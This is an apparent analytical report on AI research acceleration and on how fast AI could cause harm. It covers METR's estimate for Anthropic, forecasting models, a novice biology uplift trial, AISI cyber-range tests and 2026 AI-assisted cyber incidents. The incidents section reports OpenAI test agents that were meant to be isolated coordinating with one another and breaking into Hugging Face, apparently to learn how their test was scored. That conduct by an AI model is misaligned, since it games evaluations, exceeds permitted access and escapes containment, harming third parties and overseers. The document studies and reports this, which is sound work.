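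METR estimates that Anthropic's capabilities index, the AECI, has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Drawing on other data as well, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives the unreleased models' codenames as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, and says that Anthropic finished training the last of them in September or October. Zvi thinks these models rule out the explanation that Mythos Preview was a single jump, with normal progress before and after it. A sceptic could argue for that explanation if only the public models were counted. For example, an index that normally gains 10 points a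 year and jumps once by 9 would appear to grow 1.9 times as fast in that year, then return to 10. The newer models also raised the estimate from 1.7, which Anthropic gave in the system card for its model Haiku 5.5, to METR's 1.9.

The result surprised many people who study the question. METR had considered a marked acceleration unlikely, because research gets harder and much of AI progress depends on adding computing power. Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, according to Zvi.

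### Is AI the cause?

The index could rise faster even if AI isn't speeding up its own development. Before METR's study, Todd suggested in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that an impressive new result on agentic tasks might come from an unusually large increase in training compute. He thought AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to cause a large acceleration.

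METR could check whether computing power explained the acceleration because it had Anthropic's figures. Anthropic uses more computing power every year, but steady growth also contributed to the earlier rate of progress. If training compute quadrupled in each of two years, it would add roughly the same number of index points each year, so it couldn't explain a gain twice as large in the second. Computing power could cause an acceleration only by growing faster than before, and METR is confident that such a change did not cause this one. It doesn't express the same confidence about every other possible cause.

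Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, explains that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough could also have started the speed-up, but would not easily keep it going for a year. METR guesses that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration, based on a process of elimination, interviews and other internal evidence.

AI progress has roughly doubled its pace before without much help from AI, which weakens the argument from elimination. Epoch AI found that the best score on its capabilities index began to grow 90% faster in April 2024. In April 2026, it reported an acceleration in three of four measures and linked it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Reasoning models improved two to three times as fast as other models, in addition to a one-off jump. A new training method can therefore raise the pace for a year or more. If Anthropic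 found another such method in late 2025, the index would look much the same as under a feedback loop.

Anthropic says something like this happened with Mythos Preview. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes the company attributing the model's identifiable gains to human research, based on interviews with the people responsible. This is consistent with METR's account, in which other causes probably played a large role in late 2025 and AI's contribution has since grown. The 80% therefore applies to October 2026, not to the average of the preceding year.

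Lifland and colleagues combined METR's figures to get AI-attributable acceleration. Progress at 1.9 times the old rate is 0.9 above normal, and AI accounts for 80% of that excess:

1 + 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 1.7

This calculation combines an average over the year with a share for the end of the year, but using METR's current rate of about 2 gives 1.8, so the difference is small. The uncertainty in the inputs matters much more.

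| Pace compared with the old rate | AI's share of the excess | AI-attributable acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 80% | 1.2 |
| 1.9 | 50% | 1.45 |
| 1.9 | 80% | 1.7 |
| 3.0 | 80% | 2.6 |

The top row would fit Greenblatt's expectation. In the bottom row, Anthropic's AI would already be more than doubling the speed of progress. METR considers both possible.

### How large an uplift would this take?

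An acceleration of 1.7 in overall progress requires a much larger uplift for the people doing the research. Suppose half of normal progress comes from better algorithms and half from more computing power, and AI speeds up only the algorithmic half. That half would have to go 2.4 times as fast, since (1 + 2.4)/2 = 1.7. Suppose also that algorithmic progress rises with the square root of research labour, because experiments still take time and researchers duplicate work. Labour would then have to be about 5.8 times as productive. The formula is

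overall pace = ½ + ½ × √uplift

| Evidence | Uplift | Implied overall pace |
|---|---|---|
| METR's follow-up trial, highest estimate | 1.2 | 1.05 |
| Kwa's lower bound for Anthropic's researchers | 2 | 1.2 |
| Anthropic's staff survey, March 2026 | 4 | 1.5 |
| Anthropic's staff polls, October 2026 | 12 | 2.2 |

The last row comes from informal Slack polls, in which users of the best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, partly because people put little effort into them.

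The table's two assumptions are only illustrations, but they help explain why researchers with the same data disagree. Someone who accepts only Kwa's lower bound gets an overall pace of about 1.2. Reaching METR's central estimate requires accepting that the staff surveys are at least roughly right, or that AI helps in ways that surveys of individual productivity don't measure. For example, AI might run many small experiments overnight that no employee would have time to supervise.

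The same arithmetic explains how reality could be ahead of *AI 2027*. In the scenario, software research is 1.9 times as fast at the end of 2026, which under these assumptions would make overall progress only 1.45 times as fast.

### How far to trust the estimate

Outsiders can't check most of METR's reasoning. METR states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so the public must rely on METR's judgment more than is ideal. The redacted evidence also had several plausible interpretations, and staff at both organisations remain unsure how to combine it. In a reply reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, arguing that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would show other companies how to go faster. This concern is reasonable,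 but the redactions leave readers unable to tell whether they would have arrived at 80% themselves.

METR's study was partly independent of Anthropic. METR accepts no payment from AI companies for its work, although they give it access to models, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. But Anthropic's staff collected much of the data for this study and did some of the analysis.

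The index also favours tasks whose answers a computer can check. Companies can train models on such tasks with automatic feedback, so scores may rise faster than usefulness. In an earlier study in METR's *Notes*, roughly half of the AI-written solutions that passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified would not have been good enough for the software's maintainers. If AI research depends more on judgment than on checkable steps, a doubling of the index overstates how much AI is speeding up its own development. But METR also mentions that the index has sometimes risen more slowly than AI's real-world effects.

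METR says that Anthropic's progress during the comparison period, 2023 to 2025, may also have been abnormally slow. If the company's normal rate were 30% higher than the one METR measured, the pace would be 1.9/1.3, or about 1.5 times normal, and AI's contribution at 80% would be about 1.4. These figures cover only Anthropic, which might have been catching up with its rivals or might use AI in research much better than they do. METR's data can't distinguish these possibilities from a general change in how fast AI improves.

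METR looked for bottlenecks in algorithmic progress, training compute, experiment compute and data, which bears on the dispute about chips. It saw no evidence of limits that would prevent further progress within 12 months, but it isn't confident in this because its picture of the bottlenecks changed several times as more information arrived. Even if correct, the finding covers only the next year at speeds near today's. In *AI 2027*, algorithmic progress goes 25 times as fast once there is a superhuman AI researcher, and at that speed a manageable wait for chips to run experiments could become a very long one.

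An acceleration of 1.7 doesn't show that λθ exceeds β either, because a single large improvement in AI tools could raise the pace to 1.7 before it slowly fell back as problems got harder. If the loop is sustaining itself, the pace should keep rising. METR reports signs that some growth rates have increased further in recent months, which points towards a self-sustaining loop, but a few months is too short a period to rule out a temporary boost.

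### Anthropic's changing answer

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for the speed of AI progress. As Rodriguez explains it, the company reaches the threshold when its AI speeds up research enough to fit two years of progress into one. By then it plans to have taken serious steps to monitor its own AI development and to make its AI harder to steal.

| Date in 2026 | Anthropic's position |
|---|---|
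| August | The risk report says that its models have not reached the threshold |
| September | The system card for Claude Opus 5.5 estimates a speed-up of at least 1.5 |
| Before 10 November | An amended prospectus for investors says that it "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 9 November | The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 says that this model has not met it, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
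| 10 November | A second amended prospectus says that it has met the threshold, judging by expected future models |

METR disputed the August position in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. According to KSL, METR also said that the public version of the risk report "overall understates" the acceleration.

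Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the two November statements can both be true, though they seem to conflict. The system card describes one model, while the prospectus describes where the company expects its research to go. The prospectus is therefore a forecast, not a second measurement that confirms METR's. Part of the disagreement may also come from what people count. Progress can be twice as fast as before from all causes combined without AI alone having doubled it, and in METR's central figures AI's own contribution is a little less than a doubling.

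Anthropic is about to sell shares to the public, which gives it a reason to advertise how well its AI does research, but crossing the threshold also exposes it to demands that it slow down. McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions, said it was hard to know exactly how much AI was speeding up research, and promised the company's own analysis within weeks. That analysis would be most useful if it included the evidence behind the 80%, which he has so far been unwilling to publish.

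### How a forecasting model meets a surprise

The AI Futures Model, which Kokotajlo's group uses for its forecasts, simulates AI progress from computing power, coding labour and "research taste", meaning skill in choosing which experiments to run. Its first task is to date full automation of coding. The August version does this from time horizons, revenue and coding uplift, and its makers prefer the last of these. They assume that the quantity (uplift − 1) doubles at a steady rate:

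months remaining = D × log₂[(U₁ − 1) / (U₀ − 1)]

U₀ is today's coding uplift, U₁ is the uplift at full automation, and D is the number of months it takes the uplift's excess over 1 to double. Kokotajlo's values were 2, 20 and 5, respectively. The excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months. Counting from August 2026, the uplift would reach its full-automation level in May 2028.

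The forecast date for full coding automation depends heavily on the starting value. Kokotajlo chose 2 as a compromise between METR's follow-up trial, which suggested at least 1.04, and an Anthropic survey with an average of 4. Starting from 1.04 moves the date to the spring of 2030, and starting from 4 moves it to September 2027. The doubling time is also partly a judgment. Staff surveys implied about two months, a correction for the unusually strong Mythos Preview raised this to 3.5 months, and Kokotajlo chose 5 out of respect for colleagues who thought progress was slower.

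In August the three methods for estimating when coding would be automated gave similar dates, which the forecasters called "a somewhat encouraging sign" of robustness. Their own medians were further apart, at November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland. Others had built on the model but reached different conclusions. Kwa's simpler version, described in METR's *Notes*, has eight parameters and in February 2026 predicted 99% automation of AI research in about 2032.

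METR's study then produced a value that was very unlikely under the model. Lifland and colleagues report that even Kokotajlo's version, the most aggressive, gave less than a 4% chance of an AI-attributable acceleration of at least 1.7 by November 2026. This doesn't refute the model by itself, since events with a 4% chance do happen, but it is evidence for any rival model that gave the result a higher probability. For example, a reader might have given the model an 80% chance of being right and a faster rival 20%. If the rival gave the result a 20% chance, the likelihood ratio is 5 to 1 in the rival's favour, and the reader's confidence in the model should fall to about 44%.

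The forecasters kept the model but discarded the simulated histories that didn't match. Forecasters run a model like this thousands of times with different settings. If 40 of 1,000 runs reach an acceleration of 1.7 by November 2026, for example, they keep those 40 and base the forecast on what happens next in them. The group also used several simpler extrapolations to estimate when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive.

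| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Filtered model, matching 1.7 in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |
| Extrapolation of research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extrapolation of uplift per index point | July or December 2027 |
| Extrapolation of automation levels at Anthropic | Late 2027 |
| Extrapolation of self-reported uplift | Mid-2028 |

The filtered model gave a later date when the forecasters also required the runs to show an acceleration of 1.2 in May 2026. This extra condition removed many of the runs that reached 1.7 in November, because they were already above 1.2 in May.

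Filtering works well if the model's structure is right and only its parameters were off. If the structure is wrong, the surviving runs may have reached 1.7 through a process unlike the real one, and their later course is of little use for forecasting. Lifland and colleagues tested for both kinds of error by changing the parameters in some tests and the structure in others, but could not reach strong conclusions about the cause.

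A filter set to 1.7 also does not account for the chance that the measurement is wrong. Suppose the true acceleration has a 4% chance of being 1.7 and a 30% chance of being 1.3 under the model, and a study like METR's would report 1.7 half the time in the first case and one time in ten in the second. Multiplying these probabilities gives weights of 0.02 and 0.03, so 1.3 remains more likely even after the study reports 1.7. The filter would nevertheless discard every run with an acceleration of 1.3. The forecasters seem to have allowed for some of this. Their own forecast for the superhuman AI researcher is 2027 as a whole, not the filtered median of February. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work arrives before 2028.

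### What the reversals say about reliability

Lifland's forecast moved the most. In under three months, Lifland went from expecting full coding automation in January 2030 to expecting the superhuman AI researcher, a harder milestone, in 2027. In December 2025, the group had pushed its dates back by three to five years.

This reversal is easier to trust because it has a specific cause that readers can check. METR's study suggests that in December the forecasters underestimated AI's early help to research. The reversal also means that the forecast depended on a quantity nobody outside the companies could measure, and that two opposite guesses about it, made a year apart, both seemed reasonable to careful people.

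We can test whether a forecaster changes her mind too much. If she weighs evidence correctly, the squared changes in her probability p should, on average over many questions, add up to the fall in p × (1 − p), which measures her uncertainty. Suppose she gives an event in 2027 a chance of 45%, then 20%, 30% and finally 60%. The squared changes add up to 0.16, about 20 times the fall in her uncertainty, which only went from 0.248 to 0.240. One series proves little, since a surprising observation can justify a large change. But if the AI Futures Project published its yearly probabilities for each milestone at every update, anyone could run this check on the whole set.

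The agreement among the new forecasts also calls for some caution, because the extrapolations in the table mostly use Anthropic's index, its staff surveys or its records of automated work. Benjamin Todd, whom Zvi quotes, extrapolated Anthropic's automation data and also found that Claude would lead the company's internal research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. The August methods agreed with each other too, but their makers abandoned the dates three months later. If METR's 80% turned out to be 30%, AI-attributable acceleration would be about 1.3, close to what Greenblatt had expected before the study. Most of the forecasts that now point to 2027 would then have to move later together.

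## What do trials and incidents show about how quickly AI could cause harm?

METR's study measured how fast AI is improving at one company. For that improvement to lead to a catastrophe, a person or AI system also has to turn a dangerous capability into damage, which could take anywhere from hours to decades. A controlled test can show whether a model is able to do something dangerous, an incident shows that a person or AI system did it to a real target, and harm at scale shows that the damage kept growing because nobody contained it in time.

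Each kind of evidence tests one step towards a catastrophe. Suppose there is a 90% chance that a model is capable of some attack. If it is, there is a 20% chance that someone will use it and get past the defences this year, and then a 1% chance that the damage becomes catastrophic. The overall risk is 0.18%. A test proving that the model is capable would raise this only to 0.2%, while an incident showing that attackers are certain to use it and get past the defences would raise it to 0.9%.

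Definitions of a catastrophe vary widely. OpenAI's threshold for severe harm is thousands of deaths. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) calls a harm catastrophic when it affects roughly 10% of the world's population, or about 800 million people. It describes the more than 1,000 cases in the AI Incident Database as individual or local harm.

### A laboratory trial with novices

In July 2023 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told a US Senate subcommittee that within two to three years AI might be able to fill in the steps that would-be makers of biological weapons can't work out themselves, which could let many more people carry out large attacks. Two years later, in the summer of 2025, a laboratory near Boston was testing a very similar possibility.

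By then, AI models were doing extremely well on written tests. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* describes one of these, the Virology Capabilities Test, which has 322 multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory work that 57 virologists helped to write. OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on questions in their own specialities. But explaining why an experiment failed is much easier than carrying one out.

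For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They gave a random half access to the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters, while the other half had the internet but no AI. Over eight weeks and 39 four-hour sessions, participants worked alone on tasks modelled on building a virus from its genetic sequence. The core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. They had a fully equipped laboratory but no instructions, and had to choose the right materials from a list.

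Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). But 69% of those with AI succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of those without, and they did so about six days sooner. The group with AI was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI makes a novice 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI could therefore have lowered a novice's chances by about a quarter or more than doubled them.

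So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. It had about a 36% chance of detecting an effect if AI doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, and about a 73% chance if AI tripled them. If AI had no effect, the chance of a null result was about 95%. The null result was therefore only about 1.5 times as likely (95/64) if AI had no effect as if it doubled the odds, and 3.5 times as likely (95/27) as if it tripled them. The trial is decent evidence against a very large effect on novices in mid-2025 and weak evidence against a moderate one.

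The participants' records help explain why the benefit was so small. Models often gave them wrong DNA sequences or recommended the wrong reagents. Four in ten participants with AI never showed it a picture of their work. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, probably because it is easier to learn to handle cells by watching someone do it.

### What the trial leaves open

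Real attackers would face obstacles that the trial removed, such as obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and would have to combine the separate steps into one project. But they could take longer than eight weeks and study at home, which the participants were not allowed to do. It is hard to say which of these differences matter more.

The trial also provides little evidence about newer models. In a post for METR, one of the trial's authors writes that four new frontier models came out while it was running. Preparing and running the trial took four people more than a year. The author proposes repeating such trials about twice a year and thinks it is urgent to start designing trials with experts, who are harder to recruit and whose success at original research is harder to define.

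Experts may matter more than novices. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of this research, suggests that people with some university training in biology may benefit more from AI than novices because they ask more precise questions and can judge the answers. Someone who already has nearly all the necessary skills could also become dangerous with far less help than a novice needs.

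Other studies found larger effects, mostly on written or digital work. The review cites an experiment in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on eight sets of computer-based tasks as those with only the internet. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, found that AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for recreating a virus, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*. This is consistent with the trial's result, because many people who can write a good plan will still fail to carry it out. AISI also said that its internal studies showed novices succeeding at hard laboratory tasks with AI, which conflicts more directly with the trial. The randomised trial deserves more weight on this point because outsiders can examine its design and numbers.

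Later evidence from developers does little to settle the matter. Reflection, an AI company, ran a trial in which novices planned the reconstruction of a dangerous virus on paper, with help from either its own model, Beam, or an existing model, Kimi K3. Its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) concludes that neither model gives novices material help. The trial was too small to support that conclusion, and Reflection partly concedes this by reporting that the results were not statistically significant. Comparing Beam with Kimi K3 can show whether Beam adds to the danger, but it can't rule out that both models help novices equally.

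In the June 2026 system card for its models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic said that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. A company can therefore place a model below a threshold and still consider it dangerous if misused. These judgments don't show how soon anyone would use the model this way.

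The trial alone can't show whether Amodei's warning was right. His time range ended in July 2026, a year after the trial, and he was warning about what AI would enable, not predicting an attack.

### Forecasters misjudged the models and the people in opposite directions

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biology or biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The experts' median was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. Most participants expected AI to reach that level after 2030, but o3 reached it by April 2025, within months of the survey.

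The laboratory trial surprised forecasters in the other direction. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people before the trial how many novices would complete the core tasks.

| | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Median forecast, virologists | 40% | 30% |
| Median forecast, all 77 | 27% | 12% |
| Median forecast, superforecasters | 16% | 8% |
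| Actual result | 5.2% | 6.6% |

Forecasters had expected AI to take much longer to master the written test than it did, and then expected it to be far more useful in the laboratory than it was. Even specialists apparently overestimate how well a good score on the written test predicts usefulness in the laboratory.

The 1.5% figure also shows how conditional forecasts can go wrong. If one person had held both of the experts' estimates, 0.3% overall and 1.5% given the virology result, she could have given that result at most a 20% chance of arriving in time, because 20% of 1.5% is 0.3%. Once o3 reached that level, she should have raised her overall estimate to 1.5%. But when Parry and colleagues later surveyed a different group, its median for a similar event was still 0.3%. The two groups may have differed. Or people who think a result is five years away may also imagine everything else AI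 will be able to do by then, so the result seems less alarming when it arrives early without those other abilities.

After learning how the novices had done, 26 of the 65 forecasters who answered again lowered their estimate of the probability of a large outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The change was fairly small, but the trial concerned only one route to an outbreak, and the question also covered laboratory accidents.

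Forecasters also said their median risk estimate would rise from 0.3% to 0.7% if a repeat of the trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it. The risk would slightly more than double for a fivefold increase in the success rate. That would fit if about a third of the original risk came from people whose chances of success rose in proportion to the novices', since 0.3% × (1 + 4/3) is 0.7%. The forecasters thought such a result unlikely, predicting 7% success with AI in 2026 and 11% in 2030. Their record on the virology test is a reason not to rely much on the 2030 prediction.

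### From simulated networks to a hardened one

Tests on simulated computer networks are much closer to real harm, because an AI system that can attack a simulated network needs no laboratory, materials or manual skill to attack a real one. AISI has built several such networks, which it calls cyber ranges. One, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a company. AISI reported that by May 2026 a version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview had completed it in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. Mythos Preview also completed a 7-step attack on a simulated industrial control system in 3 of 10 attempts. Both networks were small and undefended, and the models started with access to them.

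Success at a long attack can rise suddenly even if a model's skill rises smoothly. Suppose the 32 steps were equally hard and a single failure ended the attempt. A model that completed each step 85% of the time would finish the whole attack about once in 180 attempts, and an observer might think it harmless. At about 96.3% per step, it would succeed 3 times in 10, and at 98.4%, 6 times in 10. Real models can often recover from a failed step, so these figures are only a rough guide, but a modest improvement can still look like a new threat.

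AISI also measures time horizons for cyber tasks. In November 2025 it estimated that these were doubling every eight months. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026), it shortened this estimate to 4.7 months in February 2026, for tasks completed 80% of the time. That raised the implied yearly growth from almost threefold to nearly sixfold. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded even the faster trend, and AISI couldn't tell whether this was a single jump or a new rate. The models also solved nearly all of its longest tasks, so the measure was becoming unreliable.

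A harder test, "Zero Energy", followed in December 2026. It simulates a research company with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports medians of 15.4 hours and $168 per run for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) gives just over five hours for GPT-6.2 Astra, which might be its fastest run. The network took five months to design and build, and the models solved it the first time AISI used it.

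The test still doesn't show that these models could break into a well-defended organisation. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, no human defenders were watching, and some of the usual protections were switched off for technical reasons. An error in the network's set-up gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre, the British government's cybersecurity agency, warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. But he also said the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones.

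AISI nevertheless calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling". This describes the models reasonably, since they might do better with more money or human guidance, but it poorly describes the danger to a particular bank or hospital, which depends just as much on who is monitoring the network.

A test like this gives the public some warning if the capability stays in a private, well-guarded model for a while. In 2025, AISI found that openly available models, which anyone can run without the developer's safeguards, were 6 to 10 months behind the best private ones on cyber tasks. It later found a smaller gap, but cautions that open models may take longer to match the most recent jumps in capability. If they don't take longer, defenders have less than half a year after a result like Zero Energy before criminals can freely use the same capability.

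### How long did the incidents of 2026 take to notice?

The clearest case of an AI system starting an attack itself occurred from 11 to 13 July 2026, when OpenAI agents that were supposed to be taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR investigated in August and found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages and that about 700 had joined the attack. The attack seemed to be aimed mainly at working out how the test was scored.

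Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, three days after it ended. OpenAI concluded only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, a week too late to stop the attack at its source.

In the autumn, people using AI tools attacked several governments. Canada's foreign ministry discovered a breach of its export permit system on 25 November, took the system offline and restored it three days later. Help Net Security's *Canada warns public websites could go offline after detecting AI-enabled cyberattack* (2026) reports that the minister directed officials to contact affected users on 30 November. The European Commission took much longer to disclose the attack on its systems, based on the dates in Infosecurity Magazine's *European Commission Confirms AI-Driven Cyber-Attack Took Systems Offline* (2026).

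| Target | Attack began | Discovery | Disclosure or notice to users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11 July | By 16 July; OpenAI identified its agents on 20 July | 16 July |
| European Commission | Not public | 22 October, confirmed on 26 October | 19 November |
| Canadian export-permit system | Not public | 25 November | 30 November |

We can estimate the time from start to discovery only for the Hugging Face case, because it is the only one with a known start. The other dates show how fast officials reacted once they knew. In the Commission's case, 28 days passed between detection and disclosure, and four of them were spent confirming the attack. The Commission told the affected teams separately, so some of them probably knew before the public did.

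The attackers' tool, ARTEX, is an openly available program that lets AI models run attacks largely on their own. The FBI found that criminals and others had used it since at least August. The EU's cybersecurity team warned about ARTEX on 5 November and the FBI on 13 November, both after the Commission had detected the attack on its systems. Organisations therefore had no public warning from either for about the first three months of the tool's known use. Human Events' *EU hit by cyber attack after FBI warning* quotes the FBI as saying that some intrusions went from choosing a target to privileged access in under three hours. At that speed, even a daily security review would find the attack only after the intruders had that access.

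It is unclear how much of this would have been possible without AI. The Canadian government said that many of the underlying techniques were well known and that AI helped attackers find and use weaknesses more quickly. Human hackers broke into government systems long before AI could help them. The incidents are therefore stronger evidence that AI speeds up attacks than that it makes new kinds of attack possible. They also don't show that criminals already had access to the abilities AISI measured in private models, because ARTEX can run on different models.

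The known damage was far from catastrophic. The European Commission restored most of its applications within four weeks, and WXXI News' *Canadian government detects suspected AI-assisted cyberattack* (2026) reports that an attack on Britain's welfare department forced some services offline. The Epoch Times' *Canada Admits AI-Wielding Hackers Have Been Inside Its Networks For Weeks* (2026) lists a much larger loss, the theft of $6 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, among recent AI-related incidents but doesn't explain what AI contributed. OpenAI counts economic harm as severe when it reaches hundreds of billions of dollars, and the Binance loss is well under a tenth of that, even if AI was essential to the theft.

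The outside tracker of *AI 2027* that found risks arriving ahead of predicted capabilities relied mainly on cyber results, and the biology trial does not show the same pattern. Cyberattacks using AI have moved from tests to real incidents. The evidence on biological weapons comes almost entirely from tests, where going from written answers to laboratory work has proved harder than forecasters expected.

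### Do experiments slow everything down?

A common argument against sudden catastrophe is that even a brilliant AI would need materials, equipment and time for experiments. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) restates this argument as a set of necessary conditions. To cause a catastrophe within minutes to a couple of weeks, a superintelligent system must already have the knowledge it needs or acquire it quickly. It must then quickly use that knowledge to gain control of something dangerous, and quickly use that control to do harm.

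Luuk represents intelligence as skill in choosing which idea to test. With probability β, the system picks the best available idea, and otherwise it picks at random. If a share r of all ideas would work, its chance of picking a good one is

β + (1 − β) × r

Suppose one idea in ten works. A system with β = 0.9 picks a good one 91% of the time, and a system with β = 0.1 picks one 19% of the time. Each test takes equally long for both, so the smarter system advances about 4.8 times as fast. It can't advance more than nine times as fast (0.9/0.1), however rare good ideas are.

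In Luuk's simulations, a system that always chose the best idea needed 902 units of time to finish when each test took 100 units, and 9.4 when each test took one, or roughly nine tests in both cases. If a test takes a week in a laboratory and an hour on a computer, such a system would still need about nine weeks in the laboratory but only about nine hours on the computer.

Luuk assumes a fixed time for each test, so the simulations can't rule out that intelligence could shorten some of them. A more capable AI might replace some experiments with calculations, or direct a hundred laboratories at once. Some steps would be hard to speed up in these ways, because cells take days to grow and an experiment that depends on an earlier result can't start until that result is in.

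Luuk also accepts that the argument is much weaker for purely digital targets. An attacker can try an idea against a copy of some software thousands of times a day, and the AISI tests show models forming and checking hypotheses in this way without human help. Some digital attacks also have physical effects. The Epoch Times mentions attacks on supermarket refrigeration in several European countries. A system already connected to a network can fail dangerously without any new invention.

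Another exception applies when the dangerous knowledge already exists. Someone copying a known virus only has to carry out a procedure that others have worked out. The main obstacle is then skill, so the novice trial is more relevant than any argument about the pace of science. After a release, how quickly people die depends on how fast the virus spreads, and AI plays no further part.

Physical bottlenecks are therefore a strong objection to Yudkowsky's scenario in which everyone dies within seconds, if the AI would still need to invent something in a laboratory. The objection is weak against *AI 2027*, because its takeoff begins mostly with software research and lasts nine months, long enough for dozens of week-long experiments.

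Defenders can also create bottlenecks on purpose. In the digital simulation, Luuk added ten steps that required slow outside authorisation, and the very intelligent system's advantage over an ordinary one fell from 8.6 times to 2.8 times. This works only if the system can't get around the authorisation, and developers can misjudge whether such barriers will hold. OpenAI had believed that the agents that attacked Hugging Face were isolated from one another.

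## What became of earlier warnings of sudden catastrophe?

People who doubt today's warnings about AI often recall earlier warnings of sudden disaster that came to nothing. In some cases, a forecaster called an event likely by a certain date and it didn't happen. Only these failed forecasts count directly against the forecaster's judgment, but two other kinds of warning can look just as wrong in hindsight. Officials may publish a worst case they consider unlikely, and the public may mistake it for a prediction. Epidemiologists may project what will happen if nobody acts, and people may then act to prevent it.

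### Terrorists and weapons of mass destruction

In December 2008, the Commission on the Prevention of WMD Proliferation and Terrorism told the US government in *World at Risk* that "unless the world community acts decisively and with great urgency", it was "more likely than not" that terrorists would use a weapon of mass destruction somewhere in the world by the end of 2013. The commission thought a biological attack more likely than a nuclear one. Mike McConnell, then the director of national intelligence, endorsed the assessment within a month. The Arms Control Association noted that the prediction drew more attention and criticism than any of the commission's recommendations.

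No attack on the scale the commission feared took place. Its members could reply that they had forecast one only if the world failed to act decisively, but their own later work makes this defence difficult. In its January 2010 report card, the commission said that the risk had continued to grow and gave the government an F for its ability to respond rapidly to a biological attack. The world seems unlikely to have then acted decisively enough in under four years to remove the danger, so the forecast failed.

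A determined defender could still claim that the commission's forecast came true. In his Senate testimony, *Statement of Senator Bob Graham*, the chairman counted nuclear, biological, chemical and radiological attacks as qualifying. In April 2013 a man in Mississippi posted letters containing ricin, a poison made from castor beans, to President Obama and a senator. Nobody died. That same month two brothers bombed the Boston Marathon, and prosecutors charged the survivor with using a weapon of mass destruction, because American criminal law applies the term to ordinary bombs. The commission plainly meant something much worse, since it warned in its report card of an attack that would "fundamentally change the character of life for the world's democracies". If the original sentence had included a minimum number of deaths, it would be clear whether the forecast came true.

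Three years before the commission, Senator Richard Lugar had asked experts for their own probabilities. *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses* (Lugar, 2005) reports answers from 85 of the 132 people he approached.

| Type of attack | Median, next 5 years | Median, next 10 years | Average, next 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear explosion | 10% | 20% | 29% |
| Major biological attack by terrorists, with numerous deaths | 10% | 20% | 33% |
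| Major chemical attack by terrorists, with numerous deaths | 15% | 15% | 31% |
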